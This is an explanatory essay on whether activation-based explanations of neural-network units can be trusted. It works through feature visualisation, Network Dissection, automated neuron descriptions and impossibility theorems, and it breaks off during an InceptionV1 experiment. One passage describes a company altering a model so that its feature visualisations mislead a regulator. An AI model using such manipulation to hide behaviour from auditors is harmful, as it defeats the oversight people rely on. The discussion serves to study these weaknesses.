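# How much must be known about a neural network before explanations of its units can be relied upon

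## What is an activation-based explanation, and what would make it reliable?

An activation-based explanation is a claim about what one part of a neural network detects, based on how strongly that part responds to some set of inputs. Such claims are common in interpretability, the study of how trained networks work internally, and people may come to act on them. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that reads chest X-rays and attributes a finding of pneumonia to a part labelled "lung opacity", when that part in fact responds to hospital-specific markings. A doctor who trusted the label could choose the wrong treatment.

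A neural network turns an input into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. An image enters as a list of numbers, one for each colour at each pixel. A typical layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple rule such as replacing negative results with zero, and passes the results on. During training, a program adjusts the weights a little at a time until the outputs are close to the desired ones on many examples. Usually no one decides what the numbers produced by the middle layers should represent, so researchers have to find out afterwards.

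A unit is any part of a network that gives one number per input, and that number is the unit's activation for the input. The simplest unit is a single neuron. In image networks, the unit is often a channel, a group of neurons that apply the same weights at every position in the image. A channel gives a map of numbers, which researchers usually reduce to its average or maximum. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) counts any function from inputs to single numbers as a unit. This includes directions in activation space, which are weighted sums of the neurons in a layer, and sparse autoencoder features. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of components, or features, only a few of which are active for any one input. Researchers hope that each feature will have a single meaning, and they explain it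 in the same ways as a neuron.

Suppose an image network contains a unit whose activation ranges from 0 to 1. Its activation is 0.95 for a photograph of a tabby, 0.9 for a Siamese and almost 0 for a teapot. The natural explanation is "This unit detects cats." Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) did similar work on a real network in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*. They trained it on unlabelled frames from 10 million YouTube videos and tested its neurons for sensitivity to cat faces, among other things. How much else must one know about such a unit before relying on the word "cats"? Auxiliary information is anything known about the unit or the network beyond the activations on which the explanation is based.

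### Four ways to explain a unit

Feature visualisation builds an input from scratch. *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes a procedure that starts from random noise, computes how a small change to each pixel would alter the unit's activation, shifts the pixels in the direction that raises it, and repeats. Without further constraints, the result tends to be fine-grained noise that activates the unit but doesn't look like anything recognisable. Practitioners therefore penalise sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, or shift and rotate the image slightly at random between steps. For the cat unit, the result might be a tangle of eyes, whiskers and fur. The procedure adds only what raises the activation or satisfies a constraint, which helps to separate the causes of the response from things that merely accompany cats in photographs. However, the basic procedure produces a single image,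 which shows only an input that activates the unit very strongly.

Researchers can also run a large collection of inputs through the network and keep the ones that activate the unit most, called top-activating examples. Hubel and Wiesel used a similar method in the 1950s, when they showed images to a cat and recorded the firing of cells in its visual cortex. The survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) gives nine as a common number of images to inspect, and points out two difficulties. Each image contains many things, so if all nine show a cat on a sofa, researchers can't tell whether the unit responds to the cat or the sofa. The nine may also all be of one kind, even though the unit responds to several.

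Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced inspection by eye with a calculation. It needs a probing dataset, meaning the inputs on which one records the unit's activations, and a concept set, the list of candidate labels. Their probing dataset, Broden, consists of images in which people have marked, mostly pixel by pixel, where each concept appears. For every unit they find the threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of all positions in the dataset. They enlarge the unit's activation map to the size of the image, keep the region above the threshold, and compare it with the region marked for each concept. The score is the intersection over union:

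IoU = (area in both regions) / (area in at least one of them)

If the cat unit's strong responses cover 100 pixels in total, the marked cats cover 120, and 80 pixels lie in both, the score is 80/140, or about 0.57. Bau and colleagues count a unit as a detector when its score exceeds 0.04, and label it with the highest-scoring concept. A unit that responds to something missing from the concept set will score badly, however consistently it responds.

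The choice of score also affects which label looks best, as in a toy example from Oikarinen and colleagues. Six pictures show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a unit is active on the two dogs and the cat. If the score is the share of active pictures that fit the label, "pet" and "animal" both get 1. If it is the share of pictures fitting the label that activate the unit, "dog", "cat" and "pet" all get 1. Of the three scores, only intersection over union singles out the right label, giving "pet" 1, "dog" 0.67 and "animal" 0.5.

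*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) also uses a machine to write the explanations. It studies units in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, so the inputs are texts and each unit has an activation at every token (a word or piece of a word). *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes the steps. A larger model receives texts on which the unit is highly active, together with the activations, and writes a short description, such as "references to cats" for a cat unit. Another copy of the larger model receives only the description and a text, and predicts the activation at each token. The score is usually the correlation between predicted and true activations. Because correlation measures whether two series rise and fall in proportion, a description can get a perfect score even if every predicted activation is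 half the true one.

### Two units with the same evidence

Let c(x) be a number from 0 to 1 for how clearly picture x shows a cat, and v(x) the same for the front of a car. One possible unit computes

f(x) = c(x).

Another computes the larger of two quantities,

g(x) = max( c(x), 0.8 · v(x) ).

A photograph of a car with no cat gives 0 for f and up to 0.8 for g, but both units reach their maximum of 1 on the clearest cat and their minimum of 0 on a picture with neither cat nor car. An optimiser that reaches the maximum can therefore produce the same picture for both. The nine top-activating examples are identical if the collection holds at least nine cats that score above 0.8. If cats with such scores also fill the top half-percent of activations, the regions that Network Dissection compares are the same, and so is every label's score. A language model given only the strongest inputs would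 receive the same ones for both units and could write the same description.

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

In this case the evidence needed to tell the two units apart may already exist. Anyone who looked at the moderate activations as well as the strongest ones would find the cars, if the collection contained any. It is harder to tell a unit that responds to fur from one that responds to cats when every furry thing in the collection is a cat and every cat is furry. The two units can then have the same activation on every picture, so even a complete record of activations would not distinguish them. That would require a picture of something furry that isn't a cat, such as a bear or a fur coat.

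*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) defines a visualisation method as unreliable if it gives the same result for two units that behave differently on the relevant test data. The definition also applies to labels and descriptions with little change.

### Three standards of reliability

An explanation of a unit is reliable if someone can use it to predict the unit's behaviour, within a stated error, on a stated range of inputs. Geirhos and colleagues consider three levels of ambition. Here, f(x) is the unit's true activation on input x, and p(x) is the predicted activation.

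- Exact prediction: p(x) = f(x) for every input in the range.
- Prediction within an error ε: p(x) differs from f(x) by no more than ε.
- Prediction of the nearer extreme: p(x) tells only whether f(x) lies closer to the unit's maximum or to its minimum.

Suppose the cat unit's activation is 0.62 for a photograph of a lynx. An exact prediction must be 0.62. If an error of ε = 0.1 is allowed, any prediction from 0.52 to 0.72 is accurate enough. Predicting the nearer extreme only requires saying that the activation is above 0.5. A prediction within ε of the true activation also identifies the nearer extreme, unless the true activation is within ε of the midpoint, 0.5.

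The standard is meaningful only if the permitted error is small relative to the unit's range. Someone who knows only that activations run from 0 to 1 can always guess 0.5 and never be off by more than 0.5.

The three standards have no definite meaning until someone specifies the range of inputs, because the same explanation of the same unit can meet all three on one range and fail them on another. Suppose an investigator has explained g as "cats" and so predicts c(x). On photographs of household pets with no cars, the prediction is exactly right. On a clear photograph of a car front, the prediction is 0 but the true value is 0.8, so the explanation fails all three standards.

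Geirhos and colleagues choose the widest range available, which is every input whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. This is the set [0,1]^d, where d is the number of values in one input. For the 200-by-200 colour images that Le and colleagues used, d is 120,000, and nearly all the points in the set look like static on a screen. A guarantee over the whole set covers every photograph as well as static, synthesised images and pictures designed to mislead the unit, which a guarantee over photographs alone would leave out. The right range depends on the use. An auditor who expects deliberate tampering has reason to care about static, while someone who wants to know how a network handles holiday photos has little.

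An explanation's error can also be measured in the worst case or on average. Yan and colleagues treat inputs as random draws from some source and ask how well the unit and the concept agree across that source. If one picture in a thousand shows a car front, and the error is 0.8 on that picture and zero on the rest, the average error is only 0.0008. That figure would satisfy most people, but it might not satisfy someone who relies on the unit where car fronts are common.

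Yan and colleagues distinguish two further properties. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the unit computes. Stability is how consistent the explanation is across newly drawn probing datasets. An explanation can be stable but unfaithful. For example, if every probing dataset comes from the same source, and the only furry things in that source are cats, a unit that responds to fur will get the label "cats" each time.

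### Five kinds of auxiliary information

Auxiliary information rules out rival explanations. When only one explanation that meets the chosen criteria is left, that explanation is identifiable. Auxiliary information about the cat unit comes in five kinds, which rule out different explanations.

The function class is the set of functions we assume the unit belongs to. An affine unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. A convex unit's activation on a blend of two images is never higher than the same blend of its activations on each image. Assuming a class is useful for the cat unit if the class includes f and excludes g. For a series of classes, Geirhos and colleagues have proved whether the inputs that activate a unit most and least are then enough to determine its activations on all other inputs.

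Knowing the inputs means knowing how many the investigator examined, where they came from and who labelled them. The label "cats" means something different when it is based on fifty photographs from a pet shop than when it is based on a million street scenes. Yan and colleagues derive bounds that relate the reliability of a label to the number of inputs, and Oikarinen and colleagues add that investigators should test an explanation on different inputs from those that produced it.

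The weights show how the unit gets its activation. If earlier units detect whiskers, ears and windscreens, and the cat unit has large positive weights from all of them, it may also respond to cars, even if no car has appeared in the data. Olah and colleagues call a set of such units, with the weights between them, a circuit. More loosely, a circuit is a part of the network that researchers claim carries out a particular computation. Circuits are hard to read when each unit has several meanings. Transcoders partly solve this problem by replacing a layer of the network with a sparse substitute, whose weights show how its features are connected.

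What activates a unit is separate from how the unit affects the output. OpenAI's summary of *Language models can explain neurons in language models* gives the example of a unit that activates on full stops. The unit might make a capital letter more likely in the next word, or it might advance a count of sentences, and its activations would look the same either way. To find out which it does, researchers intervene by changing the unit's activation and observing what happens to the output. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tests each explanation both as a claim about which texts activate a neuron and as a claim that the neuron plays a causal part in how the network handles the concept named in the explanation.

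The last kind of knowledge covers the network's training data, its training objective and any changes made afterwards. A network trained without images of cars has had no reason to learn a car detector, although this does not tell us how it would respond to a car. The training history matters most when the person explaining the network did not build it. Geirhos and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that wants to hide part of its model's behaviour from a regulator. The company knows that the regulator will use feature visualisation, so it alters the network to produce misleading pictures. The regulator would see a convincing picture of a cat, and would need a trustworthy record of the training and any later changes to know whether to believe it.

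## What must be assumed about a unit before its strongest inputs explain it?

The inputs that activate a unit most strongly show where its activation peaks. Predicting what the unit does on other inputs also requires an assumption about how activation can vary between inputs. Geirhos and colleagues worked out how restrictive this assumption must be for ten classes of function, ranging from a complete black box to a constant.

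### The prediction problem

The theory gives the observer more than feature visualisation does in practice, where the optimiser may miss the strongest input. The observer receives the exact lowest and highest points of the unit over the whole input range [0,1]^d, together with the activations there. These four items are the unit's summary:

Φ(f) = (x_min, x_max, f_min, f_max).

For the cat unit, x_min might be a picture of a teapot and x_max a very clear picture of a cat, with activations f_min = 0 and f_max = 1.

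The observer must now predict the unit's activation on every other input. A decoder is any rule that takes a summary and returns a prediction for each input. It could be a formula, a computer program or a person who has looked at thousands of feature visualisations. The theory puts no limit on how sophisticated the decoder is. But if two units have the same summary, the decoder has to make the same predictions for both, because the summary is the only information it has about either unit.

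The baseline in Proposition 1 is a decoder that ignores both images and always predicts the midpoint, (f_min + f_max)/2. Its error is never more than half the unit's range. The two images are useful for prediction only if they let the observer do better than this.

Theorem 1 rules out any such guarantee for five broad classes, including neural networks. For any decoder and any unit in one of these classes, that class contains a unit with the same summary on which the decoder is wrong by at least (f_max − f_min)/2 for some input.

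### Two units with one summary

The proof needs only two simple functions of a single number. The number x runs from 0 to 1, like a dial that gradually turns a picture of a teapot into a picture of a cat. Suppose the summary gives a minimum of 0 at x = 0.2 and a maximum of 1 at x = 0.8. One unit that fits, "late", stays at 0 until x = 0.5, then rises in a straight line to 1 at x = 0.8 and stays there. Another, "early", stays at 0 only until x = 0.2 and reaches 1 by x = 0.5.

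| x | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| late(x) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| early(x) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Halfway round the dial, at x = 0.5, the late unit does not respond to the half-cat, while the early unit responds to it as strongly as to a whole one. The decoder must give the same prediction, p, for both units. Its error is p if the unit is late and 1 − p if the unit is early. The two errors add up to 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more.

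The same reasoning applies to any two units with the same summary. If the largest gap between them is G, every decoder errs by at least G/2 on one of them. Geirhos and colleagues state this as Lemma 3, and most of their other proofs consist of finding two members of a class that share a summary but differ widely on some input.

Theorem 2 concerns the easier task of saying whether a unit's activation is closer to its minimum or its maximum. The same pair of units is enough to prove it. At x = 0.5, late is at its minimum and early is at its maximum, so either answer is wrong for one of them.

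These results measure error at the worst input, which Geirhos and colleagues say they chose mainly for convenience. Averaging the error over inputs instead doesn't help much for neural networks in general. If x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average gap between late and early is 0.3, so a decoder's average error on one of them is at least 0.15. The error can be larger for units that rise and fall more freely. For example, one unit can stay close to 0 except near x = 0.8, while another stays close to 1 except near x = 0.2. A decoder's average error on one of those two is then nearly 0.5.

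### Does the proof depend on ties?

Both units in the example have their extremes on whole intervals. Late is at its minimum everywhere from 0 to 0.5, and early is at its maximum everywhere from 0.5 to 1. The proof works only if the search for the extremes returns x = 0.2 and x = 0.8 for both units. A different rule for ties could distinguish the units. For example, a search that returned the smallest x at which a unit reaches its maximum would give 0.8 for late and 0.5 for early. A method that returned every maximising input would also distinguish them.

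However, tilting the flat parts slightly removes the ties but does not solve the problem. Let both units start at 0.01 when x = 0 and fall to 0 at x = 0.2. Late then rises to 0.01 at x = 0.5 and to 1 at x = 0.8, while early rises to 0.99 at x = 0.5 and to 1 at x = 0.8. Both end at 0.99 when x = 1. Each unit now has exactly one lowest point and one highest point, and the two summaries still match. The units differ by 0.98 at x = 0.5, so any decoder errs by at least 0.49 on one of them. Smaller tilts bring this error bound arbitrarily close to 0.5. The summaries also still don't determine which extreme a unit's value at x = 0.5 is nearer to, since 0.01 and 0.99 lie on opposite sides of the midpoint.

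The tilted units fall as well as rise, so they are no longer monotonic. If a monotonic unit has a single lowest point and a single highest point, they must be at the two ends of the range. But we can still build the same kind of pair from monotonic units, with nearly all of one unit's rise in the first half of the range and nearly all of the other's in the second.

### From black boxes to constants

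The table gives Geirhos and colleagues' answers for each class. They treat exact prediction and prediction within a chosen error separately, but the answers are the same for both in every row.

| What the observer knows about the unit | Can the observer predict its activation? | Can the observer predict the nearer extreme? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a black box) | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No |
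| It is a neural network that fits some data as well as possible | No | No |
| Its activation changes at a rate of at most L, and L is known | No | Only if L is small |
| It is piecewise affine | No | No |
| It is monotonic | No | No |
| It is convex | No | No |
| It is affine, with more than one input | No | No |
| It is affine, with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

"No" means that, whatever the decoder, for almost every unit in the class, the class contains a unit with the same summary that the decoder gets wrong. The exceptions are constant units and some affine ones. A decoder can still be right about some units. One that predicts late whenever it receives the summary above will be right if the unit is late, so nobody could prove that prediction fails for every unit. A decoder can also be right on some inputs when it is wrong on others. A continuous unit takes every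 value between its minimum and maximum, so even the midpoint guess is correct somewhere. "Yes" means that one decoder predicts every unit in the class exactly, on every input, which is a much stronger statement than the opposite of "No".

**Neural networks and piecewise affine units.** A function is piecewise affine if its input range divides into regions and the function is affine on each. Networks that only take weighted sums and replace negative numbers with zero compute piecewise affine functions, and a large enough network can reproduce any such function exactly. Late and early are both piecewise affine, so learning that a unit is a neural network does not rule out either one.

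Knowing that the network was trained successfully, without knowing on what data, isn't enough to rule out either early or late. Geirhos and colleagues represent successful training by assuming that the unit is the best possible fit to some distribution of inputs and labels. For the losses they consider, the best fit to each input is the average label for that input. If we draw x uniformly from 0 to 1 and label it 1 with probability late(x) and 0 otherwise, then late is the best fit. Using early(x) as the probability instead makes early the best fit. This result doesn't cover an observer who knows the data, and it applies most directly to output units, because training does not fit hidden units to labels one by one.

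In a monotonic unit, raising the inputs can push the activation in only one direction. Late and early both already satisfy this condition, so assuming it does not help either.

**Units with a known limit on steepness.** A unit is L-Lipschitz if its activation never changes by more than L times the change in its input, measured as the largest change in any one part of the input. In our example the activation has to rise by 1 as x goes from 0.2 to 0.8, so L must be at least 1/0.6, or about 1.67. Late and early have a slope of about 3.33, so both remain possible if L is at least that large. Knowing L can therefore help the observer only if L is between about 1.67 and 3.33.

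Suppose L = 2. At x = 0 the activation can be at most 0.4, because x = 0 is only 0.2 from the input where the activation is 0. At x = 0.5 it must be at least 0.4, because it has to reach 1 by x = 0.8, and at most 0.6, because it is 0 at x = 0.2. A decoder that predicts the middle of the possible values at each x is off by at most 0.2, an improvement on 0.5. It can also identify which extreme the activation is nearer to, except between x = 0.45 and x = 0.55. For any L in the useful range, the smallest error a decoder can guarantee in this example is the larger of 0.1L and 0.3L − 0.5.

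The second part of Theorem 4 misstates the lower bound on the unavoidable error in the example as 0.2L. The correct bound is 0.1L, because the two functions in the proof are 0.2L apart and Lemma 3 gives a lower bound of half that gap. The printed bound fails when L = 3, where it would require an error of at least 0.6, although the midpoint guess is never off by more than 0.5.

For images, L must be small to be useful. If a unit's activation runs from 0 to 1 and can change by 0.5 when no pixel changes by more than 0.01, its L is at least 50. Knowing that L is 50 would help only if the most and least activating images differed by less than 0.04 at every pixel, and pictures of a cat and a teapot differ by far more than that.

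**Convex units.** A convex function of one input always has a highest point at one end of its range, so we can assume a maximum of 1 at x = 1, and we also assume a minimum of 0 at x = 0. The unit can't rise above the straight line between these points, a limit we didn't have for a monotonic unit. One possible unit follows the line, so its activation is x. Another stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then rises linearly to 1. At x = 0.5 their activations are 0.5 and 0, so a decoder errs by at least 0.25 on one of them, which is the quarter of the range in Theorem 3. At x = 0.7 their activations are 0.7 and 0.4, on opposite sides of the midpoint, so we also can't tell which extreme the activation is nearer to.

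The quarter is only a lower limit, and other convex units force larger errors. If a unit stays at 0 until x = 0.98 and then rises to 1, it is 0.98 below the straight line at that point, so a decoder errs by at least 0.49 on either this unit or the linear one. In the worst case, then, assuming convexity barely improves on the midpoint guess. Convexity helps more near the minimum, because the activation always lies between 0 and x. At x = 0.2, a prediction of x/2 is off by at most 0.1.

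The graph of an affine unit with one input is a straight line, so two points determine the unit. If its activation is 0.1 at x = 0 and 0.7 at x = 1, it must compute 0.1 + 0.6x, so the two extreme inputs explain it completely.

The explanation can fail even for units with only two inputs. The units x1 and 1 − x2 both have a minimum of 0 when (x1, x2) is (0, 1) and a maximum of 1 when it is (1, 0), but at (1, 1) the activation of x1 is 1 and that of 1 − x2 is 0. This can happen even without ties. The units 0.99·x1 + 0.01·(1 − x2) and 0.01·x1 + 0.99·(1 − x2) both reach their minimum only at (0, 1) and their maximum only at (1, 0), but they differ by 0.98 at (1, 1).

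To maximise an affine unit, we set each input with a positive weight to 1 and each input with a negative weight to 0. The resulting image depends only on the signs of the weights, not their sizes. A unit that takes a 200-by-200 colour image has 120,000 weights and one constant. The images that minimise and maximise the unit give the signs, and their activations, f_min and f_max, give two equations, which is far too few to find 120,001 numbers. A unit with one input has only one weight and one constant, so two equations are enough.

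In special cases, an observer can recover an affine unit with several inputs. If the highest and lowest points of a two-input unit differ in only one input, the other input must have a weight of zero, and the problem reduces to a straight line. A minimum at (0, 0) and a maximum at (1, 1) are not enough to recover the unit, although Geirhos and colleagues wrongly count this case as recoverable. The units x1 and x2 both fit these extremes, but they differ by 1 at (1, 0).

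Explanation methods other than feature visualisation also need the function class to be restricted. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) proves related results for methods that explain a single prediction.

### Changing the search, or showing more examples

The failure for affine units depends on how the search for the strongest input works. Geirhos and colleagues note that regularisation, an extra term that penalises some images, could make affine units predictable. Suppose the optimiser maximises the activation minus the squared distance between the image and a uniform mid-grey, where every input is 0.5. Each input's weight then pushes it away from grey while the penalty pulls it back, so its best value is 0.5 plus half the weight, as long as that lies between 0 and 1.

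For the unit 0.9·x1 + 0.1·(1 − x2), the weights are 0.9 and −0.1, so the optimiser arrives at (0.95, 0.45). For 0.1·x1 + 0.9·(1 − x2), it arrives at (0.55, 0.05). Without the penalty, both searches would have ended at (1, 0). An observer who knows the penalty can calculate both weights from the point the optimiser reaches with it, then use the activation there to calculate the constant.

Removing the limits on the inputs has a similar effect. An affine unit then has no maximum unless it is constant, but a search that follows the steepest increase changes each input in proportion to its weight. The direction of the search therefore gives the relative sizes of the weights. Geirhos and colleagues expect unlimited inputs to make the task harder for most other classes.

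Neither change solves the problem for neural networks in general. A penalised search reveals a unit's slope at the point where the search stops. That is enough for an affine unit, whose slope is the same everywhere, but a nonlinear unit may have a completely different slope a short distance away.

Geirhos and colleagues say that their impossibility results also apply to top-activating examples, as long as the examples don't narrow down the possible functions too much. Each example fixes the unit's activation at one input, and a neural network can do almost anything between those inputs. For example, two simple piecewise affine units can have the same five or ten local peaks and still behave very differently close to them.

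Top-activating examples give some information about the other pictures in a collection because they come from a ranking. If the ninth-highest activation is 0.9 and the minimum is 0, every picture ranked below it has an activation between 0 and 0.9. A guess of 0.45 for those pictures is off by at most 0.45, barely better than the original maximum error of 0.5. But if the ninth-highest activation is only 0.3, a guess of 0.15 is off by at most 0.15. The list is much more informative for a unit that barely activates on most pictures. This bound applies only to pictures in the collection, so a new picture could still activate the unit as strongly as any of them.

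### Does training produce the counterexamples?

The main objection to these theorems is that they describe worst cases. They show that a unit such as early could exist, but the data and procedure used to train a real network may seldom produce one. Suppose that 95 of every 100 trained units with our summary are late and the other five are early. At x = 0.5, a decoder that always predicts late then has an error of 0 on the late units and 1 on the early ones, for an average of 0.05. Theorem 1 is still true, and it probably should matter to an auditor who has to vouch for one particular unit, but it may not matter to someone who wants a rough picture of many units.

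Geirhos and colleagues reply that their counterexamples are very simple functions, not convoluted ones that stochastic gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a network's weights, would never learn. Each counterexample, they add, belongs to a large family of similar functions. They accept that the training data may make such functions more or less likely. They think finding out how likely would require a detailed understanding of which networks result from training on realistic data, and that this would mean solving some large open problems in learning theory.

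The reply shows that training could produce the counterexamples, but it can't show how often, because the well-behaved units are just as simple. The result for trained networks doesn't settle the question either, because it lets us invent new data for each counterexample, while a real observer usually has some idea of what data the network was trained on. At least one real unit, the one in InceptionV1 that responds to both cats and car fronts, is of the troublesome kind.

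People have also made successful predictions from feature visualisations. In an experiment that Geirhos and colleagues discuss, Borowski and colleagues (2021) showed participants the most and least activating visualisations for a unit and asked which of two photographs activated it strongly. The participants did better than chance, but the task was easier than the one in the theory because one photograph had an extremely high activation and the other an extremely low one. Geirhos and colleagues point out that their theorems allow a particular observer to be right about a particular unit. The observer's assumptions would then be wrong for some other unit with the same visualisations, and there is no known way for the observer to tell in advance which unit is present.

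How much this matters depends on whether the other unit ever occurs. Geirhos and colleagues leave open whether training on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with stochastic gradient descent tends to produce the benign units. If it does, knowledge of the data and training might replace the strong assumptions about the function class. On the poster that accompanied the paper, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to explore networks and form hypotheses, not to confirm them.

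### Later work on data and training

Some later theorems describe what training would produce under idealised conditions. In *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024) assume that a small number of hidden quantities, or latents, generate each input. For a picture of an animal, the latents might include how furry it is and where it stands. In their model, each class has a typical combination of latents, and the members of the class scatter around it on the surface of a sphere. Cross-entropy is a standard measure of how far a classifier's predicted probabilities are from the labels. They prove that if a classifier reaches the lowest possible cross-entropy, its internal representation recovers the latents up to a linear transformation. Brendel co-wrote both this paper and the impossibility theorems.

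A unit that is linear in the latents is much simpler than an arbitrary neural network, but it is still an affine function of several inputs. Suppose one unit computes 0.9 × furriness + 0.1 × whiskers, and another computes 0.1 × furriness + 0.9 × whiskers. Both respond most strongly to something very furry with prominent whiskers, but the first responds strongly to a fur coat and the second only weakly. The same problem arose for x1 and 1 − x2, where the inputs were pixels instead of latents.

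Knowing that each unit follows a single latent would help more. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, identify conditions under which this happens. They compare the number of units in a layer, m, with n′, the number of independent combinations of latents that the labels depend on.

- If m is smaller than n′, the best possible representation is generally nonlinear in the latents.
- If m is at least n′, the part of the representation that affects the classification is linear in the latents. Any spare capacity can hold something nonlinear or arbitrary, because it has no effect on the loss.
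- If m equals both n′ and the total number of latents, each unit can end up proportional to exactly one latent. This also requires latents that follow a particular sparse distribution, activations that are never negative, and a preference for small activations.

Zhou and Klindt tested these predictions on simulated data. With n′ = 8, a nonlinear network had a lower loss than a linear one when the layer had two, four or six units, and both fit almost perfectly when it had eight or ten. In another test, the representations were almost perfectly linear in the latents in every setting, but single units aligned with single latents only when the data were sparse and the activations could not be negative. Even then, the alignment developed slowly, though penalising large weights sped it up.

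These results partly answer the question that Geirhos and colleagues left open. An observer who knew that a unit followed one latent could identify that latent by comparing many top-activating examples, provided the candidate latents varied independently. But to know that the unit followed one latent, the observer would first have to know how many latents mattered for the labels, how sparse they were and whether training had come close to the best possible solution. For a network trained on photographs, the number of latents is unknown because nobody has a list of the true ones.

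The observer can't fill this gap by checking only that the network makes good predictions. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (2026) points out that two networks can make exactly the same predictions from substantially different internal representations. One may discard a detail, such as the background of a photograph, while the other keeps it but ignores it in the final step. The arbitrary content that Zhou and Klindt allow in spare units is of this kind.

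Direct observations of units give mixed evidence on whether their strongest inputs explain them. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) examines neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys, using a computer model that predicts each neuron's responses to 1.2 million photographs. Some of these neurons respond in a graded, roughly linear way to how closely a picture resembles the features they prefer and the features that suppress them. For such a neuron, the strongest and weakest inputs together could be a reasonable guide to the responses in between, but the strongest inputs alone would leave out the features that suppress it.

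*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports that when a neuron in Meta's language model Llama responds to several concepts, each concept's activations tend to cluster in their own part of the neuron's range, with limited overlap. The concept that produces the highest activations may therefore be largely unrelated to the one that produces moderate activations.

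## Do trained networks meet those assumptions?

The theorems guarantee that extreme inputs explain a unit only if it is constant or affine with a single input, and a unit that responds to whole photographs is almost never either. Even without a guarantee, visualisations of trained networks might be a good guide to how units respond to photographs. Most direct tests of this have used InceptionV1, an image classifier more than ten years old.

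### Do visualisations and photographs activate the same units?

Geirhos and colleagues tested visualisations of units in InceptionV1's last layer. Each of these units stands for one of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, so it is clear what each should detect. They reasoned that if a visualisation explains how the network recognises aeroplanes, the network should process it much as it processes photographs of aeroplanes. For example, if an earlier layer has one unit for wings and another for blue sky, photographs of aeroplanes will often activate both, and a good visualisation should activate at least the one for wings.

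To compare two inputs at a given layer, they calculated the Spearman correlation between the layer's activations for each. This replaces every activation with its rank in the layer and measures how well the two rankings agree. The result is 1 if the order is identical and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. Let r_same be the average correlation between two photographs of the same class, r_diff the average for photographs of different classes, and r_vis the average for a photograph and a visualisation of the same class. The similarity score is then

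(r_vis − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff).

The score is 1 if the visualisations resemble photographs of their class as closely as those photographs resemble each other, and 0 if they resemble those photographs no more closely than photographs of something else do. For example, if r_same is 0.4, r_diff is 0.3 and r_vis is 0.32, the score is 0.2.

Geirhos and colleagues estimated that comparing all the images in ImageNet's validation set at all 138 layers and sub-layers would take about 1,800 years. They therefore chose 10 classes at random, made 10 visualisations for each, left out photographs the network misclassified, and calculated only some of the remaining correlations. They also compared every pair in the sample using cosine similarity, which is much faster to compute, and got the same result.

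The score was close to 0 through roughly the first two-thirds of the network, meaning that the visualisations of a class had about as little in common with its photographs as photographs of unrelated things did. The score rose only in the last third, where some rise is expected because each image was optimised to activate a unit in the last layer. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a good visualisation could differ from photographs in simple features, but they expect agreement in the layers that respond to parts of objects and more complex concepts. They conclude that the visualisations fail the check throughout most of the network.

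A visualisation that showed only what causes a unit to respond should score below a perfect 1, because it would leave out the sky that appears in many photographs of aeroplanes. But if it contained recognisable wings, it should still score well above 0 in the layers that detect wings.

The low scores also suggest why a unit's behaviour at its peak activation may be a poor guide to its behaviour on other inputs. In a piecewise affine network, the neurons that stay above zero determine which affine function applies to the input. If a visualisation and a photograph activate very different neurons, the unit is probably computing a different affine function for each. InceptionV1 is nearly piecewise affine, although a rank correlation only roughly measures which neurons are active.

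Unfamiliarity with anything like a visualisation during training does not seem to be enough to explain the failure. Geirhos and colleagues recalculated r_same and r_diff with photographs from two other collections. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet, but standard classifiers are roughly 10 to 15 per cent less accurate on it. NINCO contains only things that belong to none of ImageNet's classes. If unfamiliarity were enough to disrupt the network's processing, photographs of the same thing in these collections should also have had little in common. They were still much more similar to each other than visualisations were to photographs, except in the last few layers.

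This rules out moderate unfamiliarity as the explanation, but NINCO consists of photographs, and visualisations may be much less like the training data. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small classifier to tell visualisations from photographs, and it was right for 99.49 per cent of new images. Extreme unfamiliarity could therefore still be the cause, but that wouldn't make the visualisations better explanations of how the network processes photographs.

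A visualisation can also pass the check and still be misleading. Suppose every cow in the training data is standing on grass, and a unit responds only to the grass. If the unit's visualisation shows a realistic cow in a field, the image will activate much the same earlier units as photographs of cows in fields, and so will pass. Anyone who concluded from it that the unit detects cows would be wrong. For this reason, Geirhos and colleagues describe passing as necessary but not sufficient for trusting a visualisation.

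They also showed that anyone who can alter a network can change its visualisations almost at will while barely changing its behaviour on natural images.

### Are more linear units easier to interpret?

If simpler functions are easier to explain, people should find the more linear units in a trained network easier to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units in InceptionV1. For each unit, they ran feature visualisation for 512 steps from each of 20 photographs that activated it strongly. At every step, they recorded the direction in which the activation rose fastest and measured the angle between it and the previous step's direction. For an affine unit, this direction is the same everywhere, so the angle would be zero.

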